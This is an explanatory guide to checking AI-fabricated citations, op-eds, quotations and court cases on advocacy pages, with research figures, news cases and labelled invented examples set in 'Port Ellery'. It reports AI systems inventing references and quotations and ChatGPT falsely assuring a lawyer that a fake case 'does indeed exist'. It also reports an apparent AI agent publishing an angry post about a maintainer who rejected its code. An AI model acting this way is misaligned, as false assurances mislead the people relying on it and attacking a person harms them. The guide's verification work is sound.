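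Such classifiers are usually measured by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real reference. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Naser's best classifier had an AUC of 0.876 on references from the models it was trained on. To test it on unfamiliar models, Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this so that each model was left out once. The average AUC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

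An AUC of 0.834 means the classifier ranks about one in six pairs of real and "hallucinated" references in the wrong order, which is too unreliable for judging a single reference. Its training labels came from the 80-point standard, so most of the "hallucinated" examples were probably real papers cited carelessly. A short author list can also lower the matching score directly, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict the scoring formula. Naser tested it only on model-written references, so its error rate on human-written ones is unknown. It could still be useful for deciding which of 200 footnotes to look up first.

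### Invented references in published research

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to estimate how many invented references have reached the research papers that advocacy sites cite. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

Some genuine references always fail to match, so the researchers had to tell invented references from ordinary matching failures. They first removed as many ordinary failures as they could. A title search in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the references. An LLM then removed items that were not academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%, and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly, which reduced it to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search resolved some of the rest.

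The share still unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and rose sharply afterwards. Zhao and colleagues took the stable level as the rate of ordinary error and counted only the excess as hallucinated. If b is the share of references that failed to match before LLMs and u is the share that fails now, then

share of all references that are invented = u − b

chance that an unmatched reference is invented = (u − b) / u

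Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched before and 1.4% are now. Then 0.4% of all references are invented, but an unmatched reference has only a 29% chance of being fake. The method can therefore estimate the total number of fakes but can't identify which references are fake.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend continued through the last four months of the year.

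The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. The unmatched share would also have risen if researchers had begun to cite more obscure material after 2022, or if databases had fallen behind in indexing new papers. The excess was larger in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which points to LLMs, but the total may still be too high. The PubMed Central sample has about 51 references per paper, so an excess of 0.27% implies one invented reference for every seven papers. The biomedical audit that *Hallucination Detector* mentions found at least one fabricated reference in only one paper in 277 in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Fakes concentrated in a few papers cannot explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues found them spread thinly over many. The audit probably counted only references that could be shown to be false, while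 the excess includes anything else that became harder to match.

When a page mixes a few invented references with real ones, a reader who checks only a few may miss every invented one. If two of a page's 20 references are invented, someone who checks five at random will miss both 55% of the time, and someone who checks ten will miss both 24% of the time.

Fake references have also begun to appear in the places where people search for real studies. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' bibliographies, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that they could not link to any publication. Their method accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so it would have missed a fake that enough people had copied. A Google Scholar entry is evidence of a work's existence only if it leads to the work itself or to a publisher's record of it.

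### Automated reference checkers

A reference checker extracts each reference from a document, splits it into fields and compares them with database records. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free or experimental checkers on documents that contained known fakes. They judged the tools useful for early warnings but limited by extraction errors, incomplete records, gaps in the databases and inconsistent results.

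Shi and colleagues measured how much worse such tools do outside the laboratory. For a generated test set, they took 3,586 clean references from bibliographic databases and made 2,500 fakes by altering titles, authors or other details. For a real-world set, they collected 2,889 genuine references and 467 false ones from manuscripts and public archives, and checked each by hand. They tested several LLMs, GPTZero's commercial checker and their own tool on both sets. In each cell below, the first figure is for the generated set and the second is for the real-world set.

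| Checker | Fakes caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' tool | 97% → 95% | 4% → 5% | 0.959 → 0.838 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% → 75% | 14% → 14% | 0.769 → 0.571 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% → 75% | 94% → 26% | 0.594 → 0.444 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% → 78% | 0% → 48% | 0.955 → 0.331 |
| GPTZero | 72% → 72% | 17% → 47% | 0.734 → 0.313 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged references that are false, with recall, the share of false references that the tool flags. If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

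Every F1 score was lower on the real-world set than on the generated set, for two different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro was equally accurate on both sets, and its score dropped only because fakes made up 41% of the generated set and 14% of the real-world one. When fakes are rarer, the same rate of false alarms produces more false alarms for each fake caught. GPT-5.2 and GPTZero were less accurate on the real-world set. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 clean references, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine real-world ones, which often had missing or irregular details. Four out of five of its warnings on the real-world set were false positives.

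Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes resemble natural ones because GPTZero caught 72% of each. That comparison doesn't cover genuine references, where the tools failed. Their own tool did far better than the rest, but they designed it, built the test and labelled the answers, so it needs an independent trial. They also counted real papers cited with a wrong author or journal as fake, so a warning from such a tool does not mean that the source is fabricated. The LLMs in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

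Asking an ordinary chatbot whether a paper exists is no substitute for looking it up. Shi and colleagues found that chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, and that it was often impossible to tell where their evidence came from.

### Genuine works that databases miss

Zhao and colleagues' first title search failed for 4.9% of references in scientific papers. After they repaired titles and removed non-academic items, the figure fell to 1.54%, so at least two thirds of the first failures were not fakes. Real references on an advocacy page are likely to fail more often, because more of them are to material that scholarly databases leave out.

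Many books have no DOI, and a database may list only the reviews of a book, so library catalogues are better for checking whether a book exists. WorldCat is particularly useful because it combines the catalogues of thousands of libraries. The digits of a 13-digit ISBN, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, should add up to a multiple of 10. A failed test suggests that the number was invented or mistyped, but a pass proves little because one in ten random numbers would pass.

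Grey literature consists of reports, working papers, theses and similar documents that organisations issue without a commercial publisher. Campaign sites cite a lot of it. The main record is the issuing organisation's list of publications, including archived copies. National libraries keep many government reports, and university repositories hold theses. A small charity's report from 2009 may survive only as a paper copy in someone's files, and emailing the charity may be the only way to find out whether it exists.

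A search for a work in another language can fail because the reference gives a translated title while the database holds the original, or because the two spell the author's name differently. The reader should search for the title in its original language, and in the library catalogue of the country where the work was published. Searches for older works can fail because publishers began registering DOIs only around 2000 and have registered their earlier volumes unevenly. A missing Crossref record is therefore weak evidence that an article from 1974 is fabricated, and the reader should check the journal's scanned or printed volumes.

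*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, found no match for 239 of 904 references in a Semantic Scholar title search. It sensibly counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches by hand also failed and some detail in it was demonstrably false. Incomplete references did not count. On an advocacy page, a demonstrably false detail could be a page range that holds another article, a DOI that belongs to another work, or a named author who denies writing the paper. Without such a detail, a reader can fairly say only that the source could not be found.

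### Two US health policy documents

In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, headed by US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, the first investigation of the report's references, found that seven of its more than 500 sources did not appear to exist. One was cited as a *JAMA Pediatrics* paper about adolescents' mental health during the pandemic, with the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author. Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (2025) reports that the link was broken, the journal issue contained no such paper and Keyes denied writing it. She also told ABC News that she had not written it, according to McDuffie and Benadjaoud's *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies* (2025).

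Keyes has published research on this subject, so the reference is a typical mix of real and invented details. The White House blamed "formatting issues", according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected*, and did not confirm that anyone had used AI. A formatting error can explain a wrong volume number or a broken link, but the cited paper would still exist. The *Washington Post* counted 522 footnotes in the first version, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). A reader who checked five of them at random would have had about a one in 15 chance of finding one of the seven nonexistent sources.

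The other document led to a court ruling. In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the conditions for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention grants. The new funding notices required programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and cited seven articles on the subject. Two counties and two organisations that work on sex education sued. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the articles and could not find five of them as cited, according to her declaration, which the U.S. District Court (2026) in Washington quotes in its opinion of August 19. Two appeared to be made up. The other three were not in the journals named, but different journals had published articles with similar titles.

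Talmor was working for one side, but the government did not rebut the finding. Its lawyers said the emergency proceedings left no room for a full discussion. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that anyone had used AI. The citations were one of several faults in the policy, along with vague conditions and an unexplained change of course.

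Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars the department from carrying out the new policy until a final ruling. Cooper declined to restore the grants the department had already cancelled, according to Education Week (2026). The dispute continued in October, when Hennepin County accused the government of illegally awarding the programme's money to a contractor with links to President Trump, according to Fitzgerald's *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (2026).

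The three traceable references named the wrong journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs found the real articles, which also did not support the notices' claims. The department had cited one article, about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, as a source on how adolescents make decisions about sex.

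## Op-eds that were never published and quotations nobody said

An op-ed is a signed newspaper opinion article, often written by someone outside the paper's staff. A reference to one gives only the writer, newspaper, headline and date, so a reader has fewer details to check than in a reference to a study. No central register like Crossref covers newspaper articles either. But a newspaper publishes a limited number of pieces each day, so a reader can sometimes show that an op-ed never ran. It is harder to prove that a quotation is false, because records of speech are much patchier.

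### Why op-eds are easy to invent

A model that has to supply opinion pieces against rent caps will probably pair a real columnist with the right newspaper, because a well-known columnist's name appears beside the paper's name on thousands of pages of training text. The training text also contains the columnist's views, so the model only has to make up a headline, and op-ed headlines are short, ordinary phrases that state an opinion. The result is a mixed reference in which only the headline, and perhaps the date, is false. It may be most convincing to people who know the columnist's work, because the columnist could well have written the piece.

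Much of a fabricated op-ed's persuasiveness comes from the newspaper's name. Participants in a Northwestern University study said that they scanned a chatbot's citations for outlets such as CNN and trusted the answer on that basis, often without clicking, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that survey respondents trusted AI answers only as much as the news brands cited in them. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Readers of advocacy pages probably behave similarly. The most useful op-ed for a campaign is one in which a former opponent admits being wrong, and a model can produce that as easily as any other.

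In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools had to supply the headline, publisher, date and web address. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that they got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages, and it often made up an address even when it had identified the right article.

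The researchers had picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results, so the test shows that the tools failed on articles that were easy to find, not that Google beats chatbots in general. It may also understate the risk on advocacy sites, because the researchers asked for articles that existed, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for op-eds in favour of a cause may be asking for articles that don't exist.

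Newer chatbots do better on news, though the newer tests measure something different. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each drawn from a same-day BBC News report. Many of the chatbots scored above 90%, according to the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, but the right answer was always among the options. Accuracy dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong, and a prompt such as "summarise the former mayor's op-ed on rent caps" has a wrong premise if the mayor never wrote one.

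### Checking an op-ed

The steps below run from the quickest to the slowest. A genuine op-ed can fail any of them.

1. **Search for the headline in quotation marks, with the writer's surname.** A result counts only if it leads to the newspaper or a library record, because other campaign pages may have copied the reference. This step misses changed headlines. Papers often use different headlines in print and online, and may rewrite the online one during the day. A syndicated column, which many papers buy and print, can have a different headline in each. Searching again without quotation marks, for the writer, the paper and a word or two on the subject, will find many of these.
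2. **Use the paper's own search and the writer's page.** Staff columnists usually have a page listing their articles, but guest writers, including most politicians, often have none. A redesign of the site may have lost old articles, and pieces that ran only in print were never there.
3. **Search a library news database.** Nexis, Factiva, ProQuest and NewsBank hold the text of thousands of newspapers between them, and many public libraries offer at least one free. Searching by the writer's name and a range of dates gets round the headline problem. These databases often leave out syndicated columns and online-only pieces. They also lack many older articles by freelance writers, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (2001) that publishers needed the writers' permission to include them. Collections of page images have fewer such gaps.
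4. **Look at the opinion page for that date.** The Wayback Machine may have a copy of the paper's opinion section from that day or the next, and the list of headlines will include pieces that the paper later deleted. For a small local paper, it may have saved nothing that month.
5. **Ask the writer or the opinion desk.** The desk can say whether the piece ran, and the writer can say who wrote it. Either may not reply, and small papers close.

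Newspapers do remove articles, so a missing one may have been deleted rather than fabricated. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew a story on the day it appeared, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the address soon led to a 404 page. An archived copy showed that two reporters had written the story, but someone who checked only the link and the site would have concluded that they hadn't.

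Suppose the campaign against rent caps in Port Ellery cites "Rent Caps Were My Biggest Mistake", by former mayor Alma Reddick, in the *Port Ellery Courier* of 14 March 2023. An exact search for the title returns two pages, both on other campaign sites. The *Courier*'s site search finds nothing by Reddick on housing. The county library's page images show that the paper prints only on Thursdays, and 14 March 2023 was a Tuesday. The piece could have appeared online first, but an archived copy of the online opinion section from 15 March has no such headline, and the printed issues of 9 and 16 March contain nothing by Reddick except a letter about harbour parking. This is enough to say that the *Courier* did not publish the piece on or around that date. A denial from Reddick would rule out the remaining possibility, that the campaign named the wrong paper.

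Some invented articles are quicker to expose. In September 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, reported that the news site WinBuzzer had cited and linked to articles supposedly by two EFF staff members, Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin. Neither had written the article attributed to her, and neither link worked. The invented quotations also shared the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card", an odd coincidence for two people writing about different subjects. WinBuzzer's editor admitted that the quotations were bogus and blamed AI tools used for research and citations. EFF also caught WebProNews citing an article in *The Verge* that doesn't seem to exist.

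### Asking a chatbot whether an article exists

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real may work less well for a made-up op-ed than for foreign propaganda. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states, and did better than ordinary search engines. But chatbots can find what journalists and fact-checkers have written about government propaganda, whereas nobody is likely to have written about an op-ed that never appeared in a local paper.

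Without such pages, a model has little evidence to judge by. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models read news passages one at a time and judged whether each was fabricated. The models could not check events later than their training data. They flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one article in ten were fake, about four out of five of their warnings would be false positives.

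Chatbots don't reliably search the web for news or studies. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told *Wired* that this had not happened. It gave the right answer two days later, when it searched the web, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). A chatbot's denial is therefore useful only if the chatbot lists the pages it searched, so that the reader can open them.

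### Four kinds of false quotation

A quotation on an advocacy page can be false in four ways. These examples come from Port Ellery, and all the people in them are invented, including those presented as real.

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person | "Dr Mara Linden of the Port Ellery Housing Institute" condemns the caps, but there is no such person or institute. | Staff lists, company or charity registers |
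| Real person, invented words | Former mayor Alma Reddick "calls the caps a disaster", but has never said so. | The speaker, or a full record of the occasion |
| Real words, altered or moved | Housing director Paul Renner said, "We lost some permits in the first year, and then they came back." The page ends the quotation at "year". | The full transcript or recording |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | A chatbot's summary of Renner's annual report appears as Renner's own words. | The report itself |

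*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, measured how often chatbots misquote people. In mid-2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters checked answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quotation, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. These models are now well over a year old, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant inaccuracies of any sort fell from 31% to 25% between late 2024 and mid-2025.

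The chatbots in that study could search the web and were instructed to use the broadcasters' own reports where possible. As a result, many of their errors were distortions of something real. A page built with a chatbot that doesn't search the web would presumably contain more outright invention.

### Checking a quotation

The quickest check is to search in quotation marks for a distinctive run of six to eight words, preferably without names or stock phrases. It helps to try one run from each end of the quotation, because an altered quotation may still match where its wording is unchanged. If both searches fail, the next step is to search without quotation marks for the speaker's name and any number or unusual noun, since these tend to survive rewording. For example, Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of the British trade union Unite, as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up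 to £8,000", but the words in the BBC report it cited were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". An exact search for Perplexity's version would fail, but a search for Graham and £8,000 should find the original.

Finding a quotation on other websites isn't enough to verify it, because websites copy quotations from one another. In one case from the EBU's report, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. A reader who searched for the false version might have taken those reports as confirmation.

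The reader therefore has to find a record of the original occasion. Legislatures publish transcripts, though most tidy the wording, and members of the US Congress can revise their remarks before printing. Town councils usually publish minutes that summarise what people said, and many also post video with searchable automatic captions. The Internet Archive's TV News Archive has searchable captions for US television news. The reader should check the sentences before and after the quotation, the date, and the question the speaker was answering. Renner's remark about building permits shows why, because every quoted word was genuine and a search for them would succeed.

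The speaker's name, post and title also need checking as of the date of the quotation. This takes a minute or two and exposes a surprising number of fakes, since models often give a real person the wrong employer or degree. Human reporters make the same mistakes, so a wrong title is a reason to look further but doesn't prove the quotation is fake.

The last step is to ask the speaker or their press office. People forget what they said, and politicians sometimes deny remarks they regret, so a denial is most convincing when the speaker has no reason to disown the quotation.

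### Invented people

*‘News’ Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (Richman, 2026) lists five people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted as EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. None has ever worked at EFF. EFF wrote to the contacts on the site and got no reply. On 9 June, the site published another story, which quoted a "Jared Cohen" as EFF's executive director. He doesn't exist.

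EFF could spot the fakes at once because it knows its own employees, but an outsider could have done nearly as well by checking EFF's published staff list, which includes short biographies. Searching only for the name would have been misleading, because a real Jared Cohen founded Jigsaw, Google's technology and policy unit. A search for "Jared Cohen technology" returns plenty of genuine results, but none connect him with running EFF, so readers need to check that the named person holds the named job.

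Searching the whole site for the organisation's name also helps. One unfamiliar EFF expert could be a new recruit or a volunteer, but a search of News-USA Today for "Electronic Frontier Foundation" would have turned up five, none of them on the staff list. Small organisations without a public staff list are harder to check. When the *Arabian Post* quoted a "Linh Nguyen" from EFF in 2025, EFF had to ask colleagues whether anyone remembered the name, and it could not find anyone by that name working in digital privacy.

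Sometimes the speaker's name is an obvious placeholder. National Today, a site that publishes hundreds of articles a day in local-sounding sections such as "Cleveland Today", quoted a "Chief Jane Doe" of the police in Burlington, Vermont. The chief's name is Shawn Burke. Harrison Dupré, in *A Prominent PR Firm Is Running a Fake News Site*, also found the site calling the governor of Iowa Jane Doe and an astronaut John Doe. National Today rewrites other outlets' reporting without credit, so the police chief's quotation may be genuine even though the name is false.

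### Real people, invented words

In October 2025 the Tow Center set up an LLM agent to sort news alerts that mentioned the center's work. Within a week the agent was finding quotations from the center's director, Emily Bell, about Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, on sites that nobody at the center had heard of. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) names three of them, Berawang News, Leravi and Indian Defense Review, all of which attributed made-up quotations to "Dr. Emily Bell", who has no doctorate.

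All three sites gave Bell the same false title. They did not necessarily share a source, because models trained on similar text can make this mistake independently, since many directors of university research centres do have doctorates. Agreement between such sites is therefore poor evidence that a detail is true. The Berawang article also carried the byline of a real journalist, John M. Anderson, who has no connection with the site.

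A similar clue appeared in 2023, when a site called The Enlightened Mindset quoted Reuben Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge", on whether a robot could play Hagrid in the Harry Potter films. Binns works at Oxford, has a different title, and confirmed to Futurism that the quotation was false. Binns also thought it was roughly right, so checking whether it sounded like Binns would not have exposed it. A mismatch with the person's or organisation's known views is more useful evidence. One reason EFF gave for rejecting the *Verge* quotation was that it contradicted the organisation's position.

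The most useful clue on National Today was repetition. Harrison Dupré found the sentence "We must not let individuals continue to damage private property in San Francisco" in stories about the Dallas Cowboys, a biotechnology company near Boston, and a tax event held by the mayor of New York. It appears to be wholly invented. In a single story about vandalism in San Francisco, it would have looked like something a city official might say. Searching the site for a sentence from a quotation, using a search engine's `site:` operator, can reveal this repetition.

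Some quotations on National Today were genuine. An article on the actress Lena Dunham used real remarks from her interviews with the *New York Times*, *Vanity Fair* and the *Guardian*, without crediting any of them. A reader who checked only that article might have trusted the site more. The branding and public relations agency TOP runs National Today and describes it as a way to "create ownable viral moments" for brands, so its purpose is at least partly promotional.

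### Altered and moved words

Altered quotations are harder to catch than invented ones because the speaker did say something similar. Perplexity quoted a European Parliament position on Turkey as ending with the statement that membership criteria "remain unmet", where its source had "are not up for negotiation". The change turns a refusal to bargain into a failure by Turkey, but a reader who knew the Parliament's general view would not notice it.

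A real quotation can also be credited to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling a minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanies the EBU report, also counts a correct name with a misleading description as a fault. In its example, Perplexity described a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance only as a "commentator". Advocacy sites can mislead in the same way by presenting a paid lobbyist as a "local resident" or an "economist". The quotation itself may be accurate, so the reader has to check who the speaker is as well as what they said.

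### Paraphrases in quotation marks

Two of the best-documented cases of 2026 involved experienced journalists, and both blamed paraphrases.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, was a fellow at its parent company, Mediahuis. On his Substack he wrote about Journalism 2050, a *Columbia Journalism Review* project, and attributed quotations to eight journalists and academics. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, searched for the quotations in the project and then elsewhere, and found none of them. He then checked the rest of the Substack and found fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch.

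In his apology in March, Vandermeersch said that he had relied on summaries of reports that he made with AI tools, and that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. Bell, who was among the eight, argues in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that nobody can paraphrase words that never existed. Her objection seems right, because a paraphrase has an original that a reader can compare it with, and neither van den Bos nor Bell could find one for the remark about "immersive knowledge" credited to Bell. At most, then, Vandermeersch had put quotation marks around a chatbot's invention that he believed was a summary.

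The Ars Technica case is closer to a true paraphrase, though still not clearly one. The article the site withdrew was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, which then published an angry post about him. Ars Technica quoted Shambaugh as writing on his blog that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", but the blog did not contain that sentence.

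The article linked to the blog, so anyone could have discovered this. mrandish, a user of the forum Hacker News, opened the archived copy, searched the page the article cited for its last four quotations, and found none of them. The first quotation did appear on a linked page of the code-sharing site GitHub, so a reader who checked only that one would have found nothing wrong.

Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, writes about AI for a living. He said he was ill in bed and using an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations for an outline. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a reworded version of Shambaugh's text that he took for the original, according to Harrison Dupré in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Shambaugh suspected instead that the tool could not read his blog, which blocks AI programs that collect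 text, and made something up, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Edwards's account partly fits this theory, since he said the first tool failed.

Both explanations are possible because nothing in a model's output marks which sentences are paraphrases and which are inventions. Models also make errors when they have the right document. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on TikTok's legal disputes, and 30% of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The models added their own characterisation of a source or turned one person's opinion into a general fact more often than they invented names or numbers, which was rare. Putting quotation marks around such a sentence would make it a false quotation, but a search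 for the speaker and the subject would still lead to a genuine document.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is much stronger evidence against an op-ed than against a quotation. The reason is that the strength of the evidence depends on how often the same search would miss a genuine item. Suppose that a fake never turns up, and let m be the probability that the search misses a real one. Then

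odds of a fake after the failed search = odds before × 1/m

If an op-ed supposedly ran in a paper with page images online, the chance of a search missing a genuine one might be 5%. A reader who began by thinking a fake as likely as not would be about 95% sure it was fake after finding nothing. For a remark at a public meeting, the chance of missing a genuine one could easily be 50%, and the same reader would be only 67% sure. These chances are guesses, but genuine op-eds are easier to find because they are published by definition. Most speech is never transcribed, and the only record of an interview may be the reporter's notes and the resulting article. Quotations in translation have no fixed wording to search for.

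The EBU toolkit has an example of mistaking a lack of coverage in one archive for a denial. Perplexity found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's reports about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

Several missing quotations on one page are stronger evidence of fabrication than one, as with dead links, but only if the failures are independent. If a page quotes five different speeches and television interviews, a search should find at least some of the quotations. Quotations that residents gave directly to the site's writer would not turn up in a search even if they were genuine, so the reader has to check that the residents exist and, if possible, ask them about the quotations. A writer who did the interviews can usually say when and where each took place, and may have a recording.

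## Court cases that do not exist

Court rulings are much better documented than speeches. American courts have published their important decisions in numbered volumes for about two centuries, and lawyers cite each decision by its volume and page. An invented citation therefore tends to point to a page that holds a different, real case.

### The parts of a case citation

The most famous invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which ChatGPT made up for a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz.

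| Part | In this citation | Meaning | The real record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | The two sides | The court has had no party called Varghese since at least 2010 |
| Volume | 925 | The number of the book | Exists |
| Reporter | F.3d | The Federal Reporter, third series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts | Exists |
| First page | 1339 | Where the decision begins | Falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins on page 1291 |
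| Court | 11th Cir. | The appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia | *J.D. v. Azar* comes from the appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Year | 2019 | When the court decided | *J.D. v. Azar* is also from 2019 |

The last column comes from the findings in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023), in which Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. A page can hold more than one short decision. For example, "Varghese" cites an invented case at 92 F.3d 1074, where the real volume has two brief orders. But anyone who opens the volume can see everything on the page.

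### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, needed rulings that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing. He first told ChatGPT to "argue" the point, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", ChatGPT made up cases. Someone writing a campaign page would probably type similar requests.

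Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find seven of the cited decisions. Castel could not find several of them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The "Varghese" excerpt had the docket number (the number a court assigns to a case) 18-13694, which belonged to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. One of the three judges it named sits on a different appeals court. The excerpt begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then describes a claim by Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking. Another fake decision, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cites itself as a precedent.

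Some of the fake citations combined a real case name with false details. "Varghese" relies on *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008). The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, at 516 U.S. 217, on a different question, so a search for the name alone would have seemed to confirm the citation.

Schwartz had looked up "Varghese" and found nothing. He testified that he thought, "Maybe it's unpublished." That could not have been the reason, because the citation was to the Federal Reporter, which prints published decisions. When he asked ChatGPT, it answered that the case "does indeed exist".

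### Looking up a case for free

The quickest tool for US cases is CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Its Citation Lookup page opens the case that matches a citation. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that the page handles one citation at a time, so pasting in a whole paragraph checks only the first. For a page that cites dozens of cases, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lets a program check up to 250 citations at once against about 18 million citations.

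The reader also has to compare the case names, because the lookup matches only the volume, reporter and page. The citation for the fake "Petersen" case was 905 F. Supp. 2d 121, where a real case, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, begins. A program that recorded only whether the lookup found a case would accept the fake citation.

The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* suggests searching for the case name and the citation separately. This can also reveal honest mistakes. In an appeal brief that predates chatbots, the lawyers cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659, but it is at 276 F.3d 659. Searching for the citation would have failed, but searching for the name would have found the case. If both searches fail, the reader can check the printed volume or use a paid database at a law library.

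The docket number allows a separate check. PACER, the US federal courts' online record system, has the dockets of federal cases but charges for most documents. Free Law Project's RECAP archive has free copies of many of them. Most federal appeals courts also post their recent opinions on their own sites. Checking a state case may require a call to the clerk of the court.

British courts number their judgments. The neutral citation [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, for example, would mean judgment 3529 of 2024 from the criminal division of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. Readers can look up citations for free on BAILII and the National Archives' Find Case Law, which hold most of the higher courts' recent judgments. Because the numbers run in sequence, readers can also check whether the court issued that many judgments that year. This citation is fake. A prosecutor relied on it, under the name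 "R v J", when deciding to continue a case against a child, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026).

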